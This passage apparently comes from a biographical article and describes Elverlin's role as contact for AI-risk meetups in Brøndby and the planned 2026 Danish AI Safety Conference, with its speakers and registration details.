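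Elverlin was also the contact for two community conferences on AI risk in Brøndby, outside Copenhagen, which the local Astral Codex Ten meetup group organised. The first was on 25 October 2025, and its notice, *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI*, listed a half-hour presentation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a vegan dinner. The second was on 28 February 2026, and its notice had the same title.

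The national conference planned for late August 2026 was more formal. *Danish AI Safety Conference* lists technical talks, an afternoon on governance and a keynote by Rasmus Herlo of the University of Copenhagen, with free admission for up to 60 people. Lukas Galke Poech of the University of Southern Denmark was to speak on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The organisers wanted to build on three smaller gatherings and make the conference a recurring event.

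Elverlin very likely helped to organise the Danish AI Safety Conference, since he posted the announcement and it was planned for the same venue in Brøndby as the two community events, but neither the announcement nor the registration page names an organiser. The registration page showed 17 people going at one point before the event. No public account of the day has turned up.
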